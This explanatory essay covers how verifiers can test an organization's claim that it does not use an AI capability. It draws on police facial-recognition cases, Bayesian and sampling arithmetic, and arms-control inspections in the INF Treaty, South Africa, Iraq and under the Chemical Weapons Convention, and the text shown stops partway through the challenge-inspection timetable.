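# Verifying that an organization is not using a given AI capability

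## What a claim of non-use asserts, and how evidence bears on it

Verification means checking whether a state, a firm or a public body keeps a promise. Much of its method comes from arms control, where governments that gave up certain weapons let inspectors count missiles, wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and read plant records. The same problem now comes up with artificial intelligence. Defence contractors promise not to use a banned supplier's model, employers say that no software ranks their applicants, and researchers have drafted treaties under which states would not train models above a certain size. Each is a claim of non-use, a statement that a named organization does not use a named AI capability within a stated scope and period. The verifier is whoever checks the claim, which can be an inspectorate, a regulator, a customer, a supplier or an outside researcher. A declaration is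 the organization's formal statement of what it has, does or does not do.

Non-use is harder to establish than use, because one log entry can prove that somebody ran a face search, but no single record can prove that nobody did. The verifier has to infer non-use from finding no trace in the places where use would probably have left one. The strength of that inference depends on what exactly the claim covers and on how likely the verifier was to find a trace if the capability had been used.

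### Five things to fix before anyone can check

New Orleans officials said for years, under two mayors, that the city did not use facial recognition. In 2020 the city's chief technology officer told the council, "We do not currently employ any technology that does that in 2020". The city answered a public records request from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) with "The Police Department does not employ facial recognition software" and provided no documents. But The Lens' *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial* (2020) revealed that the police were running face searches through "state and federal partners". A police spokesman explained that "employ" might have referred to owning the tool. Some of the officials quite possibly believed what they said, but their statements still misled the council.

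The sentence left five things open, most obviously whom it covers. New Orleans had a policy against facial recognition, but it applied to the city's video surveillance hub, which belongs to a different department from the police. In Virginia Beach, the police department told a newspaper twice in 2020 that it had never used Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against photographs gathered from the web. Public records then showed that ten of its own detectives had signed up for accounts, the Associated Press (2021) reported. Outsiders can also act for the organization. After San Francisco banned the technology, its police asked others to attempt at least five face matches, according to a Washington Post finding cited in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Milwaukee's police acknowledged relying on neighbouring agencies' systems in several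 cases, according to ACLU of Wisconsin's *Facial Recognition*. A claim about "the department" may or may not cover staff acting on their own, subcontractors, suppliers and neighbouring agencies.

A claim of non-use also depends on how the capability is defined. "Facial recognition" can mean comparing one photograph with a file of booking photos after a crime, or scanning everyone who walks past a camera. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) describes how a private group called Project NOLA operated more than 200 cameras in the city and sent alerts to officers' phones when its software found a possible match. An ACLU advocate said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025) that local law by then allowed some facial recognition, but not live recognition by a third party. The police superintendent paused the arrangement in April 2025 because it might violate the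 ordinance. A verifier would look for different records to test the claim "we do not use facial recognition" than to test "we do not use live facial recognition."

Purpose matters because the same equipment can have both permitted and prohibited uses. *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (Liberty Investigates, 2026) reports that the council in Preston, England, has facial recognition switched on in 130 street and building cameras. The council told reporters that it keeps a watchlist (a set of images of people it is looking for) on only one of them, an indoor camera, for people banned from the town hall. Counting cameras would not settle whether Preston identifies people in the street. A verifier would need the watchlists and match records, and even those rarely include the reason for a search.

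A claim of non-use also needs to name the systems it covers. Flock, an American maker of licence plate cameras, has promised, "We will not add facial recognition to our devices." *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (Koebler, 2026) reports that another company, VIDIZMO, advertises that police can export Flock footage to VIDIZMO's platform and search it by face. VIDIZMO's chief executive told Koebler that the company had not yet run face searches on Flock footage and had not built the export tool. If VIDIZMO builds it, police could search Flock footage by face even if Flock kept its promise, which covers only its own devices.

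A claim of non-use also covers a period, and the available evidence may not cover all of it. Milwaukee's police chief banned facial recognition in February 2026, but the department's log of searches went back only to 2024, according to *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026). A verifier could therefore test a claim about 2025 against the log, to the extent that the log is reliable, but not a claim about 2022. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that prosecutions involving searches made before the ban were still in the courts that September.

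With all five fixed, the claim gets longer. An invented example is "During 2027, no officer, employee or contractor of the department will use any system, whoever owns it, to compare a face with a database of identified people in order to identify a person in a criminal investigation, or ask anyone else to do so." A verifier can tell from this claim to examine supplier accounts, requests to other agencies and case files, all within known dates. The claim doesn't cover an officer unlocking a phone by looking at it.

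### Possession, access and use

The New Orleans spokesman's defence rested on a real distinction. An organization may lack a capability altogether, have access to it only through someone else, or have it and refrain from using it for the prohibited purpose. A claim to be in the first situation is usually the easiest to check, and a claim to be in the third is usually the hardest.

To test the claim "we do not possess it", a verifier looks for software licences, purchase orders, installed programs and equipment. This search is finite, at least in principle. It is harder for software than for missiles, because anyone can copy an open-weight model onto a pocket-sized disk. An open-weight model is one whose parameters a user can download and run without contacting its developer.

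To check a claim of no access, the verifier has to look outside the organization, because a department with no licence and no server may still have officers with an app on their phones. Some local police in the United States, for example, can use a facial recognition app belonging to federal immigration agents (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). The provider has the best records of such access. When Seattle's police oversight office looked into an officer who had opened a Clearview account, it said that creating the account might not violate policy. It had to find out whether the officer had used the tool for police work, and might need records that only Clearview held (Biometric Update, *Seattle police officers use of Clearview AI face biometrics*). The New Orleans police declined to name the agencies that ran their searches when asked.

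The claim "we have it but do not use it for that" is the hardest to verify, because finding the capability does not show how it is used. San Francisco put its own departments in this position. Its law made it illegal for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition, so a verifier could test compliance by looking for the software. But manufacturers build the feature into ordinary products. San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) therefore let departments keep such products if the feature came as standard, could not be deleted and was not the reason for the purchase, provided that the department did not use it. A department that relies on the exception must certify compliance every year and post the certificate online. The exception was probably unavoidable, but it means a verifier has to establish what people do with a device as well as what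 is on it, and the evidence the ordinance requires is the department's own certification.

Evidence of use comes mainly from telemetry, the records that systems produce as they run, such as network logs, billing data, power draw and chip activity. Without these records, there may be nothing to check. The New Orleans police, for example, said they used facial recognition only in violent cases, and said in the same exchange that documentation of how often they used it was "not currently available".

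Sometimes a barred purpose is so hard to observe that the verifier does better to check a proxy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre whose location inspectors already know. Ideally, rules would forbid dangerous AI development itself, but the paper treats this as intractable for now because nobody understands the dangers well enough to say which workloads (computing jobs, such as training a model or answering users' requests) are dangerous. It settles for verifying that the chips are not carrying out large training runs, which can be detected from the physical traces that large workloads leave. A clean result therefore supports only the claim that no large training runs are taking place, and a small but dangerous job would pass.

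### What a clean check is worth

The ACLU's records request in New Orleans, which served as a check, found no evidence of use even though the police were running searches at the time. The city read the request as a question about ownership, and looking for software that the department owned had almost no chance of finding searches that the FBI ran for the department.

Detection probability is the chance that a check finds a violation if there is one. A clean check is evidence of absence in proportion to it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the chance of use that the verifier assumed beforehand, and d the detection probability. If the check never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result:

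chance of use = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that 20 of 100 police departments use a barred tool, so that p is 20%, and that a check catches use 60% of the time. The check exposes 12 of the 20 users and misses 8. The 80 departments that do not use the tool also get clean results, so 8 of the 88 clean results are wrong. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a department uses the tool from 20% to about 9%. If the check caught use only 10% of the time, it would expose 2 users and miss 18, and 18 of the 98 clean results would be wrong. A clean result would then lower the probability only to about 18%, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from it.

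Adding checks helps if they fail independently of each other. If each check catches 60% of the remaining users, 8 of the 20 are still hidden after one check, 3.2 after two and 1.28 after three, which brings the chance of use down to about 1.6%. But if all three checks examine purchase records, and the same 8 departments escape each time because they borrow a neighbour's account, the chance stays at 9% however many such checks the verifier runs. If 6 of the 20 work in a way that none of the checks could catch, the chance can't fall below 6 in 86, or about 7%, even if the checks catch the other 14.

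Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states declare about their nuclear material, distinguishes random from systematic measurement error in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Repeating a measurement averages out random error but does not reduce systematic error.

Checks on police use of facial recognition can share a blind spot that nobody designed, as in Milwaukee. The ACLU of Wisconsin asked the police for records on 16 cases that the department had cited in presentations to city commissions. At the hearing Holmes covered, an ACLU lawyer said that the police reports in "a handful" of these cases did not mention facial recognition. Conversations with defence lawyers also suggested that prosecutors had not disclosed its use to the defence in some cases. An auditor reading reports, a defence lawyer reading the disclosed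 file and a journalist requesting the case record all depend on whether an officer wrote the search down, so they are not three independent checks.

The 16 cases also provide something close to a measurement of d, because a verifier can test a check on cases where the answer is already known. If "a handful" means four, then reading the report catches about three searches in four. But the police picked these cases to show the technology's value, and the rate in ordinary files could well be lower. It would be lower still in a department that was trying to hide its searches, so a detection probability measured on careless users is of little use there.

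The starting figure of 20% is a judgement, and reasonable people will differ on it. After the same clean 60% check, someone who began at 50% should still put the chance of use at about 29%, and someone who began at 5% should put it at about 2%. This dependence on the starting figure is a serious objection to giving any single number as "the probability that they comply". The verifier would do better to publish d, with the reasons for it, and let readers supply their own p.

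### Sampling sites and records

Verifiers can rarely look everywhere. Suppose that an organization has N sites, that k of them hide a violation, and that inspectors pick n at random. They miss everything only if all n come from the N − k clean sites. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the chance of that is:

chance of missing all k = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

If inspectors visit 10 of 100 sites at random and one site is in violation, they have a 10% chance of finding it. If five are in violation, they have about a 42% chance of finding at least one. These figures can be used as d in Bayes' rule. With a prior chance of use of 20%, ten clean visits lower it to about 18% if a violator would hide everything at one site, and to about 13% if it would need five. Capabilities that need many sites are therefore easier to rule out than those that fit into one.

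The IAEA turns the calculation round and asks how many items an inspector must examine to reach a chosen detection probability. Its formula, an approximation to the one above, is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where β is the chance of missing everything that the inspector will tolerate and D is the number of defective items. The agency commonly works at three levels, 20%, 50% and 90%. For 100 sites the formula gives:

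| Desired chance of finding a violation | Visits needed if 1 site violates | Visits needed if 5 sites violate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 20 | 5 |
| 50% (medium) | 50 | 13 |
| 90% (high) | 90 | 37 |

The formula assumes that an inspector who reaches the right site will recognize the violation. The IAEA calls the chance of this identification probability, and calculates detection probability from it and the chance of selecting the right item. If inspectors at the one data centre running the forbidden job would notice it only half the time, their 10% chance of detection falls to 5%. The formula also assumes that the violation isn't moved. The IAEA's glossary lists, among other concealment methods, borrowing nuclear material from another facility for the length of an inspection to replace what the state has diverted. A computing job is easier to move than uranium, so advance notice of a visit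 can greatly reduce the chance of detection.

A different rule applies when the verifier samples events or files and wants to know how common a violation could be. If a share r of all files involves the barred tool, the chance that n random files are all clean is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who reads 300 random case files and finds no face searches can say that the rate is probably below 1%. In a department with 20,000 cases a year, that could still mean up to 200 searches. The bound never reaches zero, so the rule suits a claim such as "we rarely do this" better than "we never do this". The rule also assumes that any violation would appear in the file. If the files mention only half of the searches, the bound doubles to 6/n.

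### False alarms

So far we have assumed that checks never flag an innocent organization, but real checks sometimes do. Let f, the false alarm probability, be the chance that this happens when an innocent organization is checked. With f at 5%, the 9% in the earlier example becomes 9.5%, so false alarms hardly affect the conclusion from a clean result. They matter a great deal when interpreting a positive result, especially if violations are rare.

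If 200 of 1,000 departments use the barred tool, a check with d at 60% and f at 5% raises 120 true alarms and 40 false ones, so three in four alarms are correct. If only 10 departments use it, the same check raises 6 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about one in nine is correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of organizations in violation. Cutting f to 1% reduces the false alarms in the second case to about 10, which is still more than the true ones. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm rate at about 1% to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm lowers f, but it usually lowers d too.

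A very broad check can fail simply because it produces too many false alarms. When Milwaukee's IT department searched the city's email for "facial recognition", it found the phrase in 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025. The search probably missed little, but nobody could follow up on that many results.

Sometimes one check on an organization raises an alarm and another comes back clean. A BuzzFeed News database attributed between 101 and 500 Clearview searches up to February 2020 to the police of New Bedford, Massachusetts, or people associated with them. According to WBSM, a local radio station, the department answered that it had no such vendor on its books and that it had asked across the force and found no officer who knew the tool. These checks are weak evidence of non-use, because a vendor list misses accounts that the department never paid for, and officers whose employer asks about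 an unapproved tool have a reason to say no. If, for illustration, the prior chance of use was 20%, the database has the 60% and 5% rates used above, and the internal inquiry would catch use 10% of the time, then the database entry raises the chance of use to 75% and the clean inquiry lowers it only to 73%.

Admissions can be wrong as well. Three English councils (Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire) told a website that they used facial recognition and later told Liberty Investigates that they did not. They may have stopped using it, answered carelessly, or understood the two questions differently.

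### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Lecture slides from the IAEA link correctness to assurance that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and completeness to assurance that it has no undeclared material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies both terms to computing, where completeness means that there are no undeclared large clusters of AI chips and no undeclared large-scale uses of declared clusters.

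An inspector can test correctness by visiting the sites on the list. Testing completeness is harder because there is no list of undeclared sites. In the sampling formula, if the site in violation is not among the N, inspecting all N will not find it. Some IAEA member states have also challenged the agency's authority to look for undeclared material at all, a dispute described in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The agency refers to "credible" assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

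A claim of non-use is a declaration that lists no uses. It contains no entries whose accuracy could be checked, so its truth depends only on whether the organization has left any use out.

A baseline inventory is the first full list of relevant items and sites, against which verifiers check later changes. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request. Managed access is the set of rules that lets inspectors answer their question while the host protects unrelated secrets. Attestation is a report, signed by a machine's hardware, of which software that machine is running. Null compliance is a state in which an outsider who finds no disclosure cannot tell whether an organization is not using the capability or is breaching its duty to disclose.

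## Missiles and nuclear weapons: testing whether an inventory is complete

Three episodes between 1987 and 2004 show how far arms inspectors got in searching for undeclared items. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of missiles and let each other's officers verify it. South Africa secretly dismantled six nuclear bombs, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only afterwards admitted that it had built them. Iraq also destroyed many of its banned weapons in secret but could not prove this later, and the gaps in its account became part of the case for the 2003 war.

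### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) sets a three-year deadline and also covers launchers and support equipment. Until then, each side had relied mostly on satellites to check on the other. A former inspector, writing in The American Conservative, considers satellite images too imprecise to have deterred cheating, and recalls that the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for decades because it feared spies.

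The treaty's checks are easiest to understand as a sum. The number of missiles a country has today is the number it started with, plus those it has built since, minus those it has destroyed. The two governments exchanged data on the starting number at each site and the dimensions of each type of missile. In the summer of 1988, each tested the other's list through baseline inspections, sending teams to the listed sites to count what was there. Inspectors also watched missiles being destroyed. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading an American team to Kapustin Yar, a test range east of Volgograd, for the first elimination of a Soviet missile. The hosts gave the team complete access beforehand, so the inspectors knew what was about to be destroyed.

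By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Close-out inspections confirmed that a site had stopped its missile work. Short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year at first, checked that no missiles or missile work had returned. The American inspection agency counted 452 inspections of these kinds, according to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website.

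New production was harder to verify, because a factory can keep adding missiles after the count. Each side therefore stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's plants. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the Hercules plant, which made the American Pershing II. They examined every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans did the same at Votkinsk, near the Urals, which had made the Soviet SS-20. Neither team needed to roam the factory floor, since a finished missile had to leave through the gate. But Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile of longer range, and an SS-20 might have left the plant disguised as one, so the Americans eventually installed an X-ray scanner to look inside the canisters.

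Short-notice inspectors could visit only the places on the exchanged lists, so finding a secret store elsewhere depended on satellites and spies. The lists also covered only the superpowers' own missiles. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the inspections did not cover missiles held by West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria. Both superpowers could therefore submit complete declarations while some missiles of the banned types remained in Europe.

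### Why a ban is easier to check than a limit

Suppose a treaty allowed each side 100 missiles and one side kept 110, scattered at random over many sites. Inspectors who visited a tenth of the sites would find about 11 missiles, compared with about 10 if the country had complied. Such a count typically varies by about three by chance, so the inspectors would learn almost nothing. Now suppose the treaty allowed no missiles and the country hid 10. The same inspectors would find at least one about 65% of the time, and one would be enough to prove a violation.

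A limit on missiles also lets a country keep crews, spare parts and exercises, which can serve as cover for extra missiles. The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy even their training missiles and launchers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Any such launcher found years later would therefore have been evidence of a violation.

The advantage depends on inspectors being able to recognize the banned item. This was fairly simple with the SS-20, because the treaty banned it by name and the two sides had agreed on what it looked like. It was much harder with the 9M729, a new Russian cruise missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it broke the treaty. In January 2019 Russian officers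 showed its launch canister to journalists and foreign military attachés and said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's threshold. The Americans did not attend, arguing that nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at it on display.

The United States based its case on flight tests. According to the US director of national intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. NATO allies accepted this account, and it is more specific than Russia's denial, but the United States did not publish the tracking data outsiders would need to check it. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, according to Atomic Archive's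 *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and that October gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and facilities. The report listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the fissile isotope uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. It did not mention that much of this uranium had recently been inside bombs. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, maintained that South Africa had no duty to mention it because the treaty's obligations apply only from the time a state joins. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the IAEA's weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, agrees on the law in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023).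 A declaration could be legally complete and still omit a whole weapons programme, because it only had to list the material a state currently held.

The IAEA's member states asked it to verify that the inventory was complete. At that time the agency mostly checked that declared material was where it was supposed to be. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, inspectors recall debating whether correctness already implied completeness, and then settling on the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the director general's office during these years.

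The inspectors' main tool was material accounting. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into an enriched product and depleted leftovers, called tails, and loses a little along the way. Because this process does not create or destroy uranium-235, an inspector who knows how much went in and how much is in the tails can work out how much should be in the product. The inspector then compares that figure with what is in the vault. If the vault holds less, someone has either hidden material or measured badly.

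Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, did this calculation from outside, using figures that South African officials had released or that had otherwise become public. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, and the tails from the pilot plant averaged 0.456%. For about 371 tonnes of tails, that difference implies that roughly 945 kilograms of uranium-235 had been removed. After allowing for the plant's start-up periods and for reactor fuel, Cochran estimated that the highly enriched product should contain about 758 kilograms. He inferred from South African statements that the actual stock was 88 to 105 kilograms below the calculated amount, a difference large enough for about two bombs.

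South Africa said the missing uranium-235 was still in the tails. This was plausible, because depleted uranium is worth so little that the plant's managers had never measured it carefully. The tails' average uranium-235 content, 0.456%, had a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Over 371 tonnes, that is about 263 kilograms, or 526 kilograms at the usual two standard errors. The shortfall was well within this margin, but a real diversion of the same size would have been too. If errors were normally distributed and inspectors had set an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate, hiding 100 kilograms would have triggered it only about 10% of the time. Measuring the tails again would have narrowed the margin, but as Cochran pointed out, the shortfall could have grown as easily as shrunk.

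Because the balance alone was inconclusive, the IAEA looked for evidence that did not depend on the tails. South Africa at first offered the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient and also obtained accounting records and records of shipments between plants and electricity consumption. Agreements of this kind require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors used them to reconstruct fifteen years of operation with hand calculators. They also worried about forgery, so they took samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper and agreed that the documents were as old as they appeared. One inspector told PNNL that he had never doubted the records, because the operators who filled them in had personal quirks that would have been hard to fake.

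The first results were mixed. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance of the pilot plant and another at a larger plant that made reactor fuel. It also reported that the operating records agreed with each other and with the declared production, and that the team had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. The pilot plant's discrepancy became much smaller after four more visits and a closer study of particular operating periods and shutdowns. The inspectors also estimated the amounts the plant could have made, given how it had actually run. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) called it "reasonable to conclude" that these amounts "are consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". The IAEA did not give either discrepancy in kilograms. It had postponed work on the larger plant's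 discrepancy, which involved uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb.

Site visits could miss things that the accounts might catch. In 1992 the team asked to see Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert. It found a corrugated-metal building that its hosts described as a store and workshop, took environmental samples, and found no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa had never exploded a device there, but it had dug two test shafts in the 1970s, and Stumpf later wrote that an iron shed was built over one of them in 1987. The team had very probably been inside that shed, but samples that could have revealed an explosion could not reveal an unused shaft under the concrete floor.

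South Africa let the IAEA team visit every place it asked to see, but did not mention its nuclear weapons programme for nearly seventeen months after its initial report. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, and had dismantled them all. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, told PNNL that the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself, because the declared stock of highly enriched uranium was more than anyone would need to run one research reactor.

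The inspectors now had to check that the bombs were gone, but most of the paperwork had just been destroyed. De Klerk had ordered this a week before his speech. Records did survive of the highly enriched uranium that had passed between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms maker, and an audit showed that all of it had been returned. The builders' logbooks also survived, and the team matched the identification numbers in them against leftover components. It interviewed the programme's leading staff and visited its workshops, vaults and test ranges. Other parts of the history could not be recovered. For example, nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because the staff had thought of it as ordinary metal.

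The IAEA concluded that its findings in South Africa "are consistent with the declared scope of the nuclear weapons programme" and that its team had "found no indication to suggest that there remain any sensitive components" in usable form. These statements describe the result of a search and do not certify that nothing was left. The agency did not formally state that all of South Africa's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities until 2010, as Kelley notes, although South Africa had cooperated throughout.

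### Iraq's missing proof

Iraq started very differently. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks, inspectors had found undeclared plants and tonnes of undeclared material. According to Kelley, a deputy leader of the nuclear team from 1992, Iraq then admitted to its weapons facilities over a period of years, as inspections exposed them.

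In March 1992 Iraq disclosed that it had held back some weapons after the UN order, and said that it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq had kept two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. The secret destruction violated the order, which required international supervision. It also left inspectors unable to work out how many weapons remained, because Iraq had misled them about how many it had made and had not kept adequate records of how many it had destroyed.

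How completely inspectors could verify Iraq's inventory depended on the weapon. UN inspectors eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, because the supplier knew what it had sold and wrecked engines can still be counted. Chemical and biological agents were harder to account for, because liquid poured into the ground leaves little to measure. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector for these weapons, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document suggested Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Blix described the bombs as unaccounted for, meaning that the records didn't show what had happened to them, but the American and British governments cited gaps of this kind as evidence of hidden weapons.

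Bayes' rule shows what was wrong with inferring hidden weapons from missing records. Suppose an official thought it 70% likely that Iraq was hiding weapons. If nine in ten states that had destroyed their weapons could produce records, and one in ten cheats could forge them, then missing records should raise that estimate to about 95%. But Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons secretly and without proper records. If so, records would be missing whether or not the weapons still existed, and the estimate should have stayed near 70%. It could not fall either, because Iraq had destroyed the evidence that would have distinguished it from a liar. Iraq was by then telling the truth about having no stockpiles, but its earlier concealment gave people good reason to start from a high estimate.

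Inspectors, as well as Iraq, destroyed evidence. Kelley writes that the inspectors feared their mission would soon end, so they blew up buildings and broke up equipment before anyone had studied them, and lost the history of Iraq's centrifuge designs. When they later asked Iraqi officials about such items, the officials sometimes replied that the inspectors had destroyed them and ought to know. The first of Kelley's six lessons from these cases is to analyse evidence thoroughly before destroying it.

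After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country more freely than any earlier inspectors had. It found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and judged that Iraq had itself destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. The group's head, Charles Duelfer, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction in 1991 and had no stockpiles, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). These findings supported Iraq's claim about its stocks, but the group also judged that Saddam Hussein had always intended to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

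The nuclear inspectors were more accurate than the political debate of 2003 implied. They reported before the war that they had found no revived nuclear programme, and Kelley says that the survey group later confirmed virtually all of their findings. Kelley was one of the inspectors, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the survey group worked for the American government, which had argued that the programme had been revived.

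South Africa, too, had dismantled its weapons in secret and burned most of the papers. But it had kept the enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make, and the production records of the plant that enriched it. Inspectors could check its account against both.

### What software has instead

Models are so easy to copy that a count of known copies has little value, and copies don't have to pass through a single checkpoint like the gate of a missile factory. A verifier can recognize an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's file, but changing a single number in the model changes the hash. One confirmed copy on a company's server would still prove possession, as one SS-20 missile would have. But if engineers have retrained the model, the two sides may argue about whether it is still the banned one, much as the United States and Russia argued about the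 9M729 missile.

Inspectors have already faced the copying problem with paper records. Perricos told PNNL that the team loaded South Africa's remaining weapons records onto trucks and burned them in the desert, and he conceded that copies might exist. According to the IAEA report, South African officials said they had made their computerised weapons-testing equipment useless by destroying its software, but the report does not describe any check of this claim.

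Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, handed over a set of bomb drawings and said it had never used them. Kelley and a French colleague could not prove that nobody had studied the drawings, so they used them to list the machine tools and explosives a builder would need, then looked for those. The same approach could work for a very large AI model, which needs a lot of specialized hardware to run, but it is not much use for a small model that runs on a laptop.

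Computing has no real equivalent of uranium-235. Tails from 1978 were still in their cylinders in 1993 and could be measured more accurately, whereas a finished computing job may leave nothing behind except its output. A verifier can still estimate capacity, as the IAEA did for the pilot plant. Proposals to account for AI chips use the number of chips, their running time and the electricity they drew to calculate the most computing that could have taken place. A company could still run a banned model for an hour without creating a discrepancy in the account.

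Of the evidence used to check weapons inventories, production records have the closest AI equivalent: server logs, bills and access records. These can be more detailed than the South African operators' records, but they are easier to alter, and inspectors cannot check their age by dating the ink. An outside party can make later changes detectable by keeping its own copy of the logs or storing a hash of each day's log. Many organizations also delete logs on a schedule to save money or protect privacy. An organization that does so may end up like Iraq, with a true claim and no records to support it.

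An organization can also cooperate with a software audit, and can easily invite an auditor. South Africa's case suggests that the host can keep some secrets. It refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or its military delivery systems, and Kelley considers that neither restriction prevented a conclusion. The case also shows that a host can grant every request for access and still leave out the most important fact, so the auditor needs some way to work out what to request. A company that has stopped using a banned supplier's model can help most by letting an outsider copy the accounts, logs and configuration files before it removes anything. A clean server does not show when the company stopped, which could have been the night before the audit.

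## Chemical weapons: challenge inspections and Syria's declaration

South Africa let inspectors visit every site they asked to see, and Iraq had to do the same after losing a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state have inspectors sent to a suspected site in another member state, even if the host objects. No state appears to have ever used this procedure, called a challenge inspection. In Syria, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, spent more than a decade questioning the government's declaration by other means. Since that government fell in December 2024, inspectors have been able to check their doubts against what they find in the country.

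### How a challenge inspection works

Article IX of the convention sets out the procedure (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), and an annex sets the timetable (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). Any member state may request an inspection of any place under another member's control. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. The request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule that the host may be breaking, and the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can give the exact location later, as long as the director-general can pass it to the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

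The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three quarters of all its members must vote against it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. A member that stays away or abstains therefore helps the inspection go ahead. If an inspection instead needed a majority in favour, a suspect could block it with the support of half the Council.

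The inspectors come from the OPCW's own staff, and none may be a national of either state. The accuser may send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report has to record the refusal. For a site that the host has never declared, the main time limits are:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns of the inspection and the location | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
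| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team's arrival in the country |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| Team gets access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to base |
| Draft final report goes to the host | 20 days after the inspection |

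Much of the 108 hours is for negotiating the perimeter. If the host rejects the perimeter the accuser drew, it can propose another, which must enclose all of the first. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter stands. Meanwhile, the team secures the site and logs, photographs and films the traffic at every vehicle exit. It can inspect departing vehicles, subject to limits that protect unrelated secrets, but it can't search people who leave or their private cars. It can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter.

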